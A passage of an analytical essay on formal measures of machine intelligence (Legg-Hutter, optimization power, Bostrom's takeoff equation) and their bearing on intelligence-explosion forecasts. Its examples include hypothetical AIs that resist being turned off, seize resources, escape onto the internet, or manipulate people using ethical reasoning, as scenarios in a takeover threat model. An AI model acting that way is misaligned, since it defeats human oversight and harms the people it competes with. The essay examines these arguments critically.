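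Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, did some of that work. They built a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. In outline, it works like this:

1. Generate a random program in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, which takes care of the weighting.
2. Treat the program as an environment. It reads the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards between −100 and +100.
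3. Discard programs that run for too long.
4. Run each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that random behaviour averages zero.
5. Repeat with thousands of programs and average the agent's rewards.

Legg and Veness tried their test on six agents, from one that acted at random to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In runs of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the order they expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter runs MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. More search effort consistently raised its score, but letting it model longer histories seemed to stop helping after a certain point.

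This test is usable and measures more than skill at one game, but there is little evidence that it is valid. The agents ranked as experts expected, but all six were simple programs, and the expected order came from the same theory that produced the test. In a related experiment by other researchers, which Legg and Veness describe, people played a reinforcement-learning test with a handful of states and did no better than a simple learning algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. They may well be right, but the result also suggests that a very abstract test can fail to measure most of what makes humans capable.

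### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's formula needs a reference machine, a particular universal computer on which to measure the lengths. Environments with lists are simpler in a language built around lists than in one built around logical rules, and the reverse is true of logical environments.

Legg and Hutter point out that switching from one universal computer to another changes complexity by at most a constant, because each can simulate the other with a program of fixed length. But the weights depend exponentially on complexity, so a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

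In the example above, suppose a different machine makes chess a 2-bit environment and the alternating buttons a 6-bit one. The generalist now scores about 0.113 and the specialist about 0.264. By this definition, the specialist is now more than twice as intelligent as the generalist, even though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen to almost any ranking. In their simplest construction, an agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with none. If the chosen machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on that action. An AIXI built for some other machine scores near the bottom if its first action is the wrong one. On some machines, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as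 possible.

A bad choice of machine also harms AIXI itself, since AIXI uses the weights as its initial beliefs. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" set of beliefs in which any departure from some fixed policy probably leads to hell. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects a little reward from doing so, and because it never tries anything else, it never learns that the hell doesn't exist. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, AIXI does the same, which is worse than random guessing.

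One reply is to add exploration, so that the agent sometimes tries actions it expects to go badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions this remedy. Exploration helps the agent, but it does not settle which machine to use when scoring agents. The other reply is to insist on a natural machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no accepted account of what a natural one is. One could require that the machine be easy to simulate on a standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

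In practice the problem may be milder than the theorems suggest. Legg and Veness got much the same results when they varied some details of their BF machine. They also argue that very powerful agents would score well on any machine if they could practise on samples first, though Leike and Hutter's proofs do not include such practice. But Legg and Veness tested only one basic machine, and they call the dependence on this choice perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. Because the choice can reverse the ranking of agents, the definition is precise only once the machine is fixed.

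### Hutter on whether intelligence can explode

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) applied the theory to Chalmers's argument. He largely agreed with Chalmers but thought Chalmers had avoided the question of what it would mean for intelligence to explode. *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a 2018 survey, cites Hutter's paper for the objection that it is unclear how to measure intelligence in such predictions.

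Much of Hutter's paper separates intelligence from speed. Hutter considers a society of simulated people on computers that keep getting faster. If their surroundings speed up at the same rate, the only change they notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see the simulation accelerate until they can no longer follow it, and after that it may look like noise. Speed has exploded without either group observing an explosion of intelligence.

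Speeding up only the agent gives it longer to think about each decision, so it should choose better. Even then, limited information may restrict how much anyone can do.

Hutter then considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a perfect player, so intelligence cannot explode in a world that consists only of that game. Chess also has a perfect strategy, though it would take far too long to compute. Suppose that perfect chess scores 1 and successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. These scores level off, but if one measures intelligence by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as play approaches perfection.

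This is the rescaling that Chalmers worried about. Hutter prefers the original, bounded scale, on which a tiny step towards perfect play is a tiny gain in intelligence. That seems reasonable for chess, but he acknowledges that in a society of machines close to AIXI, a minute advantage might decide which of them survives. If so, the bounded scale would be correct but a poor guide to what happens.

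Hutter thinks this century may see a technological explosion that deserves to be called a singularity, and that it would bring an explosion of speed but not necessarily of intelligence. He doubts that humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence, but cannot rule it out.

Hutter nevertheless expects people to lose control. Once AI systems build further AI systems, he argues, those that seek computing resources will spread and the others will die out. If they expand by turning more and more matter into computers, humans will have to compete with them for it and will probably lose. This is a linking argument, but it depends on competition for resources and faster computers, not on any particular value of Υ. Hutter remarks that bacteria are good at surviving and replicating without being very intelligent.

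### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's measure starts from a result instead of an average over environments. In a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, he describes a powerful intelligence as something that steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. To measure how well it has done this, one needs a ranking of the outcomes by preference and a way to count them. Then:

optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

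Suppose a machine controls ten switches and its goal is to turn them all on. Only one of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible settings meets that goal. If the machine succeeds, the share of settings at least as good as the one it achieved is 1/1,024, so its optimization power is 10 bits. If ten settings had been at least as good, its optimization power would be about 6.7 bits. Each extra bit halves the share, so 20 bits correspond to a share of about one in a million.

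But the same machine doing the same thing can get different scores, depending on how the outcomes are counted or weighted. If all that matters is how many switches are on, there are 11 outcomes, from none to ten. Counting each of these once gives a share of 1/11 and only about 3.5 bits. Another option is to compare the result with what would have happened without the machine. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, uses a default distribution of this kind. If each switch had a 90% chance of being on anyway, all ten would have been on about 35% of the time, and the score would be about 1.5 bits.

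Physical facts can sometimes determine which count is right, as they might for switches, but how to count the possible futures of a company or a country is much less clear. Yudkowsky says nobody can calculate exact optimization power for the vast majority of real problems. He treats it as an ideal to compare practical methods with, much as Legg and Hutter treat Υ.

Readers of the post raised several counterexamples. One compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same, which leaves only two acceptable outputs (all ones or all zeros) and gives a score of 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must form a pleasant song when played as a music file. The second task scores lower because far more outputs qualify, even though it requires a composer's skill and the first requires only a few lines of code.

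Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the pattern at once. Someone who had to guess at random, and learned only whether each guess was right, would find the task harder than the song. He thinks the human sense of what is impressive is a more complicated notion, which one should build on top of optimization power. This answers the objection, but it means the number of bits does not measure difficulty in the ordinary sense.

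Another reader imagined a very unintelligent person with the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. This person can bring about outcomes that Einstein could not, without being cleverer than him. Yet another imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads. It vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its search for any sign that the coin survived. By Yudkowsky's formula, it has exerted at most about one bit of optimization, since the coin would have landed tails half the time.

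The coin example makes it particularly hard to infer loss of control from a score. The machine is about as far out of human control as one can imagine, yet it has the lowest score of any machine in this section that achieved its goal. Its danger comes from everything it does on the way to that goal, which the formula does not measure.

Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires a system to work in many areas and not waste resources, in addition to the optimization measured in bits. A human engineer, for example, can look at a beehive and a beaver's dam and design a dam with a honeycomb structure, which neither bees nor beavers could do. Natural selection also works across many areas, but very slowly. Efficiency is also central to François Chollet's definition of intelligence. Breadth and efficiency improve Yudkowsky's definition considerably,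 but he gives no formula for combining them with bits into one number.

### Yudkowsky's doubts about definitions

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) doubted that his definition suited the debate about an intelligence explosion. He compared the demand for a definition to asking early scientists what they meant by "fire". They could have answered that fire is the release of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed in, and they would have been wrong. They would have been wiser to point at the hot, bright stuff coming off the burning sticks and then investigate it.

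He therefore suggests describing intelligence by examples, as the "smartish stuff" that lets brains play chess, price bonds, invent guns and work out gravity. He adds that if a machine could build a giant structure around a star, it would not matter much whether anyone called the machine intelligent.

This is a good reply to people who try to refute a forecast by finding fault with a word. Yudkowsky applies it to Matt Mahoney's definition of self-improvement, under which a program improves itself only if its complexity rises while it is cut off from the outside world. Such growth is provably extremely slow, but this matters only if a machine needs it to invent powerful technology, and Yudkowsky thinks it plainly does not.

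The reply is a weaker defence of a quantitative forecast. Nobody can yet point at a superintelligence as early scientists could point at a fire. Those scientists could also ask why fire was hot without knowing how much of it there was, but Yudkowsky's question is about amounts. He asks whether improvements in thinking lead to further improvements, and at what rate.

He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When k is below 1, a chain reaction dies out. At a k of 1.0006, the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. If k had been 1.0006 without the small share of neutrons that arrive late, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

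Whether an intelligence explosion occurs would depend on a similar number for reinvested thinking. Improvement would die out if the number were below 1 and run away if it were far above 1. Enrico Fermi could predict when the reactor would sustain itself because he could count neutrons and understood uranium. Yudkowsky says that we don't understand thinking that well, and suggests reasoning about growth in things that people can observe. He proposes that each side write down its assumptions about returns precisely enough for past observations to contradict some of them. This would be better than arguing about the word "intelligence", but it is a research programme that does not yet provide a measurement.

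Yudkowsky bases his argument about danger on separate claims about the goals AI systems would have. He argues that a very capable machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals give it a reason to gather resources that people also need. As with Hutter, the definition of intelligence does not itself establish the conclusion.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI describe intelligence as two kinds of work: predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. Steering is more or less the old idea of optimization, and Steven Pinker, a critic of forecasts of uncontrollable superintelligence, also defines intelligence in relation to goals. Prediction is easier to test, because one can compare forecasts with what happened. Testing steering still requires someone to specify the goal, the resources available and what would have happened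 otherwise. This account is easier to understand than the 2008 formula, but it does not provide a common scale for measuring prediction and steering.

### Alexander's ordinal measure

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, the mathematician Samuel Alexander argues that a machine that designs another will normally be more intelligent than the one it designs, contrary to what Good and Yudkowsky would expect.

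His measure uses ordinal numbers, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the counting numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω × 2, ω² and much larger ordinals. Ordinal numbers have a richer structure than the ordinal scales of measurement theory, though both concern order.

A computer program can stand for an ordinal. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. One that prints that program stands for 1, and one that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. In general, a program that prints only programs of this kind stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all of theirs. One that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever therefore stands for ω. Reaching larger ordinals requires spotting a pattern and going beyond it, which Alexander thinks takes creativity and the ability to generalise.

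His agents do nothing but list the mathematical facts that they know, forever. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than all those for which it knows a program. His main theorem says, roughly, that if A knows B's code and knows that B is truthful, then A is more intelligent than B. The proof is short:

1. Because A knows B's code, it can write a program that prints every program B knows to stand for an ordinal.
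2. Because A knows that B is truthful, it knows that all of these really do stand for ordinals.
3. A therefore knows that its new program stands for an ordinal too, one larger than any that B knows.
4. So A's intelligence is greater than B's.

Alexander then argues that a machine designing another would presumably know the new machine's code and make sure that it did not believe mathematical falsehoods. By the theorem, the designer would be more intelligent than the machine it designed, so intelligence would decrease with each generation instead of exploding.

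He also has an argument for readers who reject his measure. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever. From ω, for example, the first step down reaches a finite number, such as a million, and at most a million steps remain. So there can be no infinite chain of machines in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next.

A finite chain can still be very long. If each generation of Chalmers's machines were 10% more intelligent than the last, they would become a thousand times as intelligent in 73 generations. Alexander's result allows chains of that length, and even chains of a million generations. Someone who accepts the theorem but rejects the measure has no reason to expect an explosion to stop early.

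The idealization also leaves out most of what people worry about. Alexander's agents have unlimited time, draw every logical consequence of what they know, and neither act on the world nor observe it. Such an agent can derive everything a program will ever work out from the program's code, but real designers cannot. Deep Blue's programmers knew its code, yet as Yudkowsky notes, they could not predict its moves, or they would have been at least as good at chess themselves. The creation may be faster than its designer and find in an hour what the designer would need a thousand years to derive, but Alexander's measure does not count this advantage.

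Designers may also be unable to establish that a machine is truthful, in which case the theorem does not apply. Alexander points out that two machines could each write half of a third machine's code and keep that half secret. Neither would know the whole code, so the third machine could rank above both.

Alexander claims only that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion". His argument does not work as evidence against one, however, because by the same reasoning, human designers who knew a machine's code and could vouch for its mathematics would rank above the machine even if it beat them at everything they tried. Yudkowsky's reply to Mahoney also applies here, since a machine does not need to know larger ordinals than its designer to break into a bank or design a better chip.

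### Which definitions have a usable test

Of these definitions, only Legg and Hutter's has led to a general test that someone can run. That test, AIQ, can rank simple learning programs, but it has not placed humans and advanced AI systems on one scale. Optimization power is easy to calculate for small problems with an agreed way of counting outcomes, such as the one with ten switches, but not for the problems that matter in a takeover. Alexander's measure has no practical test, because applying it would mean waiting forever while a machine listed what it knew.

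Precise definitions of machine intelligence exist, and some support theorems. But Υ has an upper bound, optimization power does not determine the rate of growth, and Alexander's ordinals decrease from one generation to the next. Anyone who uses a mathematical definition to predict an intelligence explosion, or to rule one out, has to explain why that definition captures the abilities that would let a machine escape control.

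## Bostrom's equation for the growth of intelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the idea of an intelligence explosion as an equation. He also defined superintelligence as a mind that thinks far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom offers this much-quoted definition tentatively, and the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) notes that Bostrom concedes a similar preliminary definition is vague. The quoted definition is looser than Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, because "virtually all" allows exceptions and somebody has to decide which domains are of interest. But one could still apply it by comparing machines with people, without a scale of intelligence.

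The equation asks for much more:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's equation, optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. Yudkowsky uses the same term for a different quantity, which he measures in bits. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or the effort needed for each extra unit of intelligence. If people put in 10 units of effort a year and each unit of intelligence takes 5, intelligence rises by 2 units a year.

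*Superintelligence 6*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, calls this equation "true by definition". Dividing the effort by the gain gives the recalcitrance, so no observation could contradict the equation. Bostrom's forecast comes from his further assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance will change.

Bostrom expects optimization power to rise once machines reach human level, first because success attracts money and researchers, and later because the machine does more of the work of improving itself. He calls the point where the machine starts to do most of this work the crossover. He also expects recalcitrance to fall, and concludes that the step from human level to superintelligence will probably take minutes to days (a fast takeoff) or months to years (a moderate one), though he does not rule out a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

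### From exponential growth to infinity in 18 months

Suppose the machine supplies all the optimization power, in proportion to its intelligence I, and recalcitrance is a constant k. Then:

dI/dt = I/k

The left side is the rate at which intelligence, I, changes over time. A machine that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If it doubles every 18 months, it grows a thousandfold in about 15 years.

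Bostrom gets a far more dramatic result from falling recalcitrance. He supposes that before the crossover, people apply a roughly constant effort c, and that the system's capacity doubles every 18 months anyway. Constant effort can do this only if each unit of improvement gets cheaper as the system improves, so that recalcitrance equals 1/I. Then the machine starts adding its own effort. The timings that Thorstad reports from Bostrom's model fit this version of it:

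dI/dt = (c + I) ÷ (1/I) = (c + I) × I

The clock starts when the machine contributes as much as the people do, so I = c.

1. Before the machine helps, intelligence grows at the rate c, which doubles it every 18 months.
2. At the start of the clock the rate is c + c, or twice as fast.
3. After one doubling the rate is 3c, after two it is 5c, and after three it is 9c.
4. The doublings therefore take 7.5 months, 4.7 months, 2.7 months, 1.5 months and so on. There are infinitely many of them, and together they take 18 months.

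Thorstad gives 7.5 months for the first doubling, 17.9 months for a thousandfold increase and 18 months for infinity. The thousandfold figure is closer to 17.97 months, so the growth from a thousand times the starting level to infinity would happen in the last 19 hours.

Probably nobody in the field expects intelligence to become literally infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of self-improvement, treats the infinite value as a sign that the model must break down before that date, though it might describe much of the growth well until then. The study also shows that intelligence can become infinite in a finite time only if the time needed to produce each new generation shrinks towards zero. If building and training a successor always takes at least a week, intelligence cannot become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are.

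Thorstad gives a good example of how such curves end. A famous 1960 model fitted world population to the same kind of curve, called hyperbolic, and predicted infinitely many people by 2026. The population did grow from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. But it was only a little over 8 billion in 2026, and Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He also rejects the assumption that produces the 1/I, because the semiconductor industry had to put ever more effort into research to keep chips improving, which means the recalcitrance of hardware rose. Bottlenecks are another problem. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a program without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the program gets at most ten times faster.

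Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance look like advantages that developers would use early. He suggests that a machine of human level might improve greatly by reading the whole internet. A commenter on the reading-group post asks why such a machine would not have read most of it before reaching human level. This happened with language models, which companies trained on huge amounts of web text when the models were still much less capable than people.

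### Benthall on units and rising recalcitrance

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom provides no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. Benthall still finds the equation useful for making intuitions explicit. He uses it to explore the possibility that recalcitrance rises with intelligence, which he says Bostrom does not mention. A system might find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one.

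Benthall supposes that optimization power and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, I. For example, if optimization power is 2I + 1 and recalcitrance is I + 1, intelligence grows by 1.5 units a year when I is 1, 1.91 when I is 10 and 1.99 when I is 100. The yearly gain never reaches 2, so growth is nearly linear, and Benthall concludes that there would be no explosion.

He is wrong to say Bostrom ignores this possibility. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expects steeply diminishing returns from improving human minds through public health and diet, and eventual diminishing returns from improving computer emulations of brains. But Bostrom doesn't expect recalcitrance to rise much for AI in the period that matters.

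The assumption makes a large difference. In the table below, the machine supplies all the optimization power, and its intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 unit a year.

| Recalcitrance | Type of growth | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | Hyperbolic (infinite after 1 year) | 6 months | Just under 1 year |
| Stays constant | Exponential | 8 months | 7 years |
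| Rises as the square root of I | Quadratic | 10 months | 61 years |
| Rises as I | Linear | 12 months | 999 years |
| Rises as I² | Slower than linear | 18 months | 500,000 years |

The first doubling takes between 6 and 18 months in every row, so it would be hard to tell the rows apart from that doubling alone, especially with noisy data. Yet the time for a thousandfold increase ranges from one year to half a million years.

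Linear growth could also be dangerous. Because the unit of intelligence is undefined, we don't know how large a gain of 2 units is. If one unit were the difference between a mouse and a human, a steady gain of 2 units a year would be alarming.

### The limits of improving prediction

Benthall's second argument tries to avoid the vagueness of "intelligence" by focusing on one specific skill, prediction. Prediction helps with almost any goal and with several abilities that Bostrom considers dangerous, such as hacking and social manipulation. Benthall argues that if machines cannot greatly improve their own predictions, they cannot cause an intelligence explosion by themselves.

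He models prediction with Bayes's rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) ÷ P(D)

P(H) is the prior probability of a hypothesis. P(H|D) is its probability after seeing the data, and depends on how well the hypothesis predicted them. A machine that works this way can improve in four respects:

- **Accuracy.** It can do the calculation more exactly, but never better than perfectly.
- **Speed.** It can find a faster method, up to the limit of its hardware.
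- **The prior.** It can start with better probabilities. Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way to choose them without data, so a better prior would be luck.
- **Data.** It can learn from more informative observations. This has no upper limit, but the machine has to get them from the outside world.

So a machine that only rewrites its own code will eventually stop getting better at prediction. This is certainly true of some problems. A program that predicts the tosses of a fair coin will be right half the time, no matter how it rewrites itself.

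The most serious of several objections raised in a LessWrong discussion of *Don't Fear the Reaper* is that the existence of a limit on intelligence doesn't show that the limit is near the human level. An exact Bayesian calculation over every hypothesis is far beyond any human, so a machine could improve enormously before the difficulty of achieving perfect accuracy limited it. One reader noted that the brain uses about as much power as a light bulb and has to fit through the birth canal, which suggests that human abilities are far below what physics allows.

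Another reader objected to Benthall's treatment of the prior, arguing that a machine can learn from experience which kinds of hypothesis tend to succeed and use this in the next problem. Good reasoning also depends on finding simple models when time and memory are short, and Bayes's rule does not supply these. The same reader pointed out that, to prevent an explosion, recalcitrance would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence over the range in question, not just be high. Benthall gives little evidence that it rises this fast.

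Finally, a machine might not be confined to its own code. If it could get onto the internet, it would have far more data than it could process, and possibly more hardware. Benthall acknowledges that hardware and data depend on the machine's surroundings, and suggests regulators pay more attention to them. He also says his argument is not decisive. It still usefully narrows the question, because people can score predictions against what happens.

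### Why an explosion depends on the scale

Bostrom and Benthall disagree about whether recalcitrance falls or rises. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence, so the answer depends on what counts as a unit.

Suppose that a test gives a machine a score of I = 10^t, where t is the time in years. Intelligence grows tenfold every year, which looks like an explosion. Now take the logarithm of each score:

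J = log₁₀ I = t

On the new scale, intelligence rises by exactly one unit a year. On a third scale, 1 − 1/I, progress almost stops after the first year. All three scales rank the machines in the same order, so we cannot use an ordinal test to determine which is right. The tasks in the table are invented.

| Year | I | log₁₀ I | 1 − 1/I | Task that a machine first does that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
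| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Translates a novel well enough to publish |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | Writes and maintains a banking app |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 0.99 | Runs a profitable company unaided |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.999 | Designs and builds a better chip factory |

Recalcitrance also depends on the scale. Suppose the second year's progress took 90 researcher-years and the third year's took 900. On the first scale, these years added 90 and 900 units of intelligence, so growth was exponential and recalcitrance was constant at one researcher-year per unit. On the logarithmic scale, each year added one unit, so growth was linear and recalcitrance rose from 90 to 900 researcher-years per unit.

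This works for any curve that keeps rising, because scoring each machine by the date on which the curve reached its level turns the curve into a straight line. Even growth to infinity can be rescaled this way. If I = 1/(1 − t), with t in years, intelligence becomes infinite after a year, but 1 − 1/I equals t, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. This is Hutter's chess example in reverse, since infinite intelligence on the first scale is a perfect score on the second.

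A member of the *Superintelligence 6* reading group raised the same difficulty with more familiar examples, asking whether one computer is twice as smart as another because it can calculate twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few more days ahead.

The last column of the table is the same on every scale. A machine first runs a profitable company in year 2, whether its score is 100, 2 or 0.99. The order of the tasks and the time between them also stay the same, because time has a scale that everyone accepts.

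People can therefore test forecasts of this kind without defining intelligence. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) recounts that the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. His forecast proved wrong 19 years later, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history.

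Bostrom could state his takeoff speeds in the same way. Minutes, months and decades are clear units, and only the two endpoints are vague. One could, for example, replace "human level" with a machine that can do any office job, and "superintelligence" with one that can design and build a working fusion plant without help. If the second followed the first within a week, it would be natural to call that an explosion, and measuring intelligence on a logarithmic scale would not change how long it took.

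Using the date when a machine first does a task has drawbacks too. If machines do twenty tasks for the first time in one month, after years with only one, that looks like acceleration, but whoever chose the list may have included twenty versions of the same task. The first success may also come long before a machine can do the task reliably. And these dates are evidence about control only if the tasks have something to do with control.

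Another option is to measure computational efficiency instead of intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that recent economic models often do this, which avoids the "extremely thorny issues of how to measure intelligence". Efficiency has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that it has doubled. But the paper adds that such a model describes an explosion in efficiency or in the amount of AI labour, not an explosion of intelligence.

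### What more computing power buys

Thorstad's hardware example also looks different on a logarithmic scale. The 33-million-fold increase in transistors is about 25 doublings, or one every two years. If each doubling adds the same amount of intelligence, then intelligence has grown linearly for fifty years, whereas if intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, computers have become 33 million times more intelligent. The number of transistors is measured on a ratio scale, but we can't determine from it how to convert transistors into intelligence.

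Thorstad prefers something closer to the first conversion, and cites Thompson and colleagues as evidence. They collected records from five fields and estimated how much performance improved with each tenfold increase in computing power:

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit |
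| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Finding oil (one company, BP) | Drilling success higher by 43 percentage points |

Thompson and colleagues conclude that performance improves linearly as computing power grows exponentially. Differences in computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the variation in performance, although the protein estimate rests on only five systems. *The Curve of Capability*, an essay arguing that AI capability will not suddenly explode, generalises the pattern. Its author once added half a megabyte of memory to a home computer and much later added 2,048 megabytes to another, and the two upgrades felt about equally useful.

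The improvement in chess programs is linear when measured in Elo points but exponential when measured in odds. Elo ratings predict the results of games, and by the standard formula, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies the odds by about four. Chess programs used about 100 million times more computing power in 2019 than in 1957, which is eight tenfold increases. At 242 points each, these add up to 1,936 Elo points, or odds of about 69,000 to 1 in favor of the 2019 program over the 1957 one.

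Thorstad could reply that the odds still grow more slowly than computing power, quadrupling for every tenfold increase. But this also depends on the scale. If we ignore draws, the odds of winning two games in a row rather than losing both are the square of the odds for one game. Those odds grow sixteenfold for every tenfold increase in computing power, so on this scale performance grows faster than computing power.

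The protein and oil results could not have grown exponentially for long, because a score out of 100 and a success rate both have a ceiling. Forecast errors at least have natural units and a true zero. The error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. But if we measure accuracy as 1 divided by the error, a steady fall in the error becomes accelerating growth. By that measure, cutting the error by ⅓ of a degree improves accuracy by about 6% when the error starts at 6 degrees, and by 50% when it starts at 1 degree.

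So these results can't establish that intelligence grows linearly when hardware grows exponentially. They do show how much computing power specific improvements require. If the trend holds, a weather service that wants to reduce its error from 3 degrees to 2⅔ needs ten times as much computing power, regardless of how the result is scored. This supports Thorstad's more modest point that growth in hardware does not automatically carry over to the things people want from it.

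The computation needed for a fixed task can also fall quickly. IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer, examined 200 million chess positions a second. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a single personal computer from 1994. A forecast based only on hardware would leave out such improvements in software.

### Two meanings of intelligence

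A good scale would not remove every difficulty with the word. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for danger relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". They reconstruct it as follows:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)
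3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning above all a risk of human extinction.

They say the first premise uses "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, the broad human kind and more of it, while the second uses it to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains, but when he introduced the orthogonality thesis in 2012 he took intelligence to be roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning". If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

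Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of intelligence throughout the argument. With general intelligence, they think the second premise fails, because people can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons, and a machine far more intelligent than us should be able to as well. With instrumental intelligence, they doubt the first premise. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but endangers nobody, because it computes only moves on the board.

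To become dangerous, a Go program would have to reason about more than the game. It might realize that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of this could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They consider it arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought but not the second. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum post on their paper, they add that AI may still be an existential risk and that they object only to this argument for it.

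The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Suppose a superintelligent machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, so it uses its present one and picks whichever would lead to more paperclips. In most situations, that means keeping its present goal. The machine can therefore reflect on its goal without finding a reason to change it.

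Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and offer a mountain of paperclips if it agrees. The first machine would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips.

He deals with the forbidden thoughts in a similar way. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing all humans is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it would conclude that killing them is not bad in itself. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", it could agree that killing them is bad but not care or act on that conclusion.

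This answers the charge that the argument is invalid. A machine can be very good at reasoning about ethics and use that ability to manipulate people. Müller and Cannon's charge holds only if understanding ethics would also change what the machine does. Häggström agrees that it could, but only if three claims that philosophers dispute are all true: there are objective moral truths, sufficiently intelligent beings can discover them, and anyone who discovers them must act on them.

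Häggström's reply has a weakness similar to the one in Bostrom's equation. He defines a machine's goal operationally, as whatever the machine acts to achieve. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximizer could not come to realize that ecosystems matter more, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. On this definition, no apparent change of goal could count as evidence against the stability of final goals. Häggström concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

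One could test the assumption by recording what a system pursues, giving it arguments and new information, and checking whether it still pursues the same thing. An intelligence score would not settle the question, because both papers are about superintelligent machines and differ on what such machines would pursue. Müller and Cannon do not think their objection makes AI safe. They expect that highly capable instrumental AI could do great, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

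## Pinker and Aaronson on whether superintelligence needs a definition

Müller and Cannon objected to an argument that uses "intelligence" in two senses. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes the more basic complaint that "general intelligence" has no clear sense at all. In June 2022 he debated this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks we don't need to define superintelligence to see that it is possible. Aaronson (2022) published both sides on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* and kept arguing in the comments.

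GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that wrote fluent text but made silly mistakes, prompted the exchange between Pinker and Aaronson. People disagreed about whether larger versions would stop making such mistakes, and whether it would mean anything if they did.

### As many intelligences as goals

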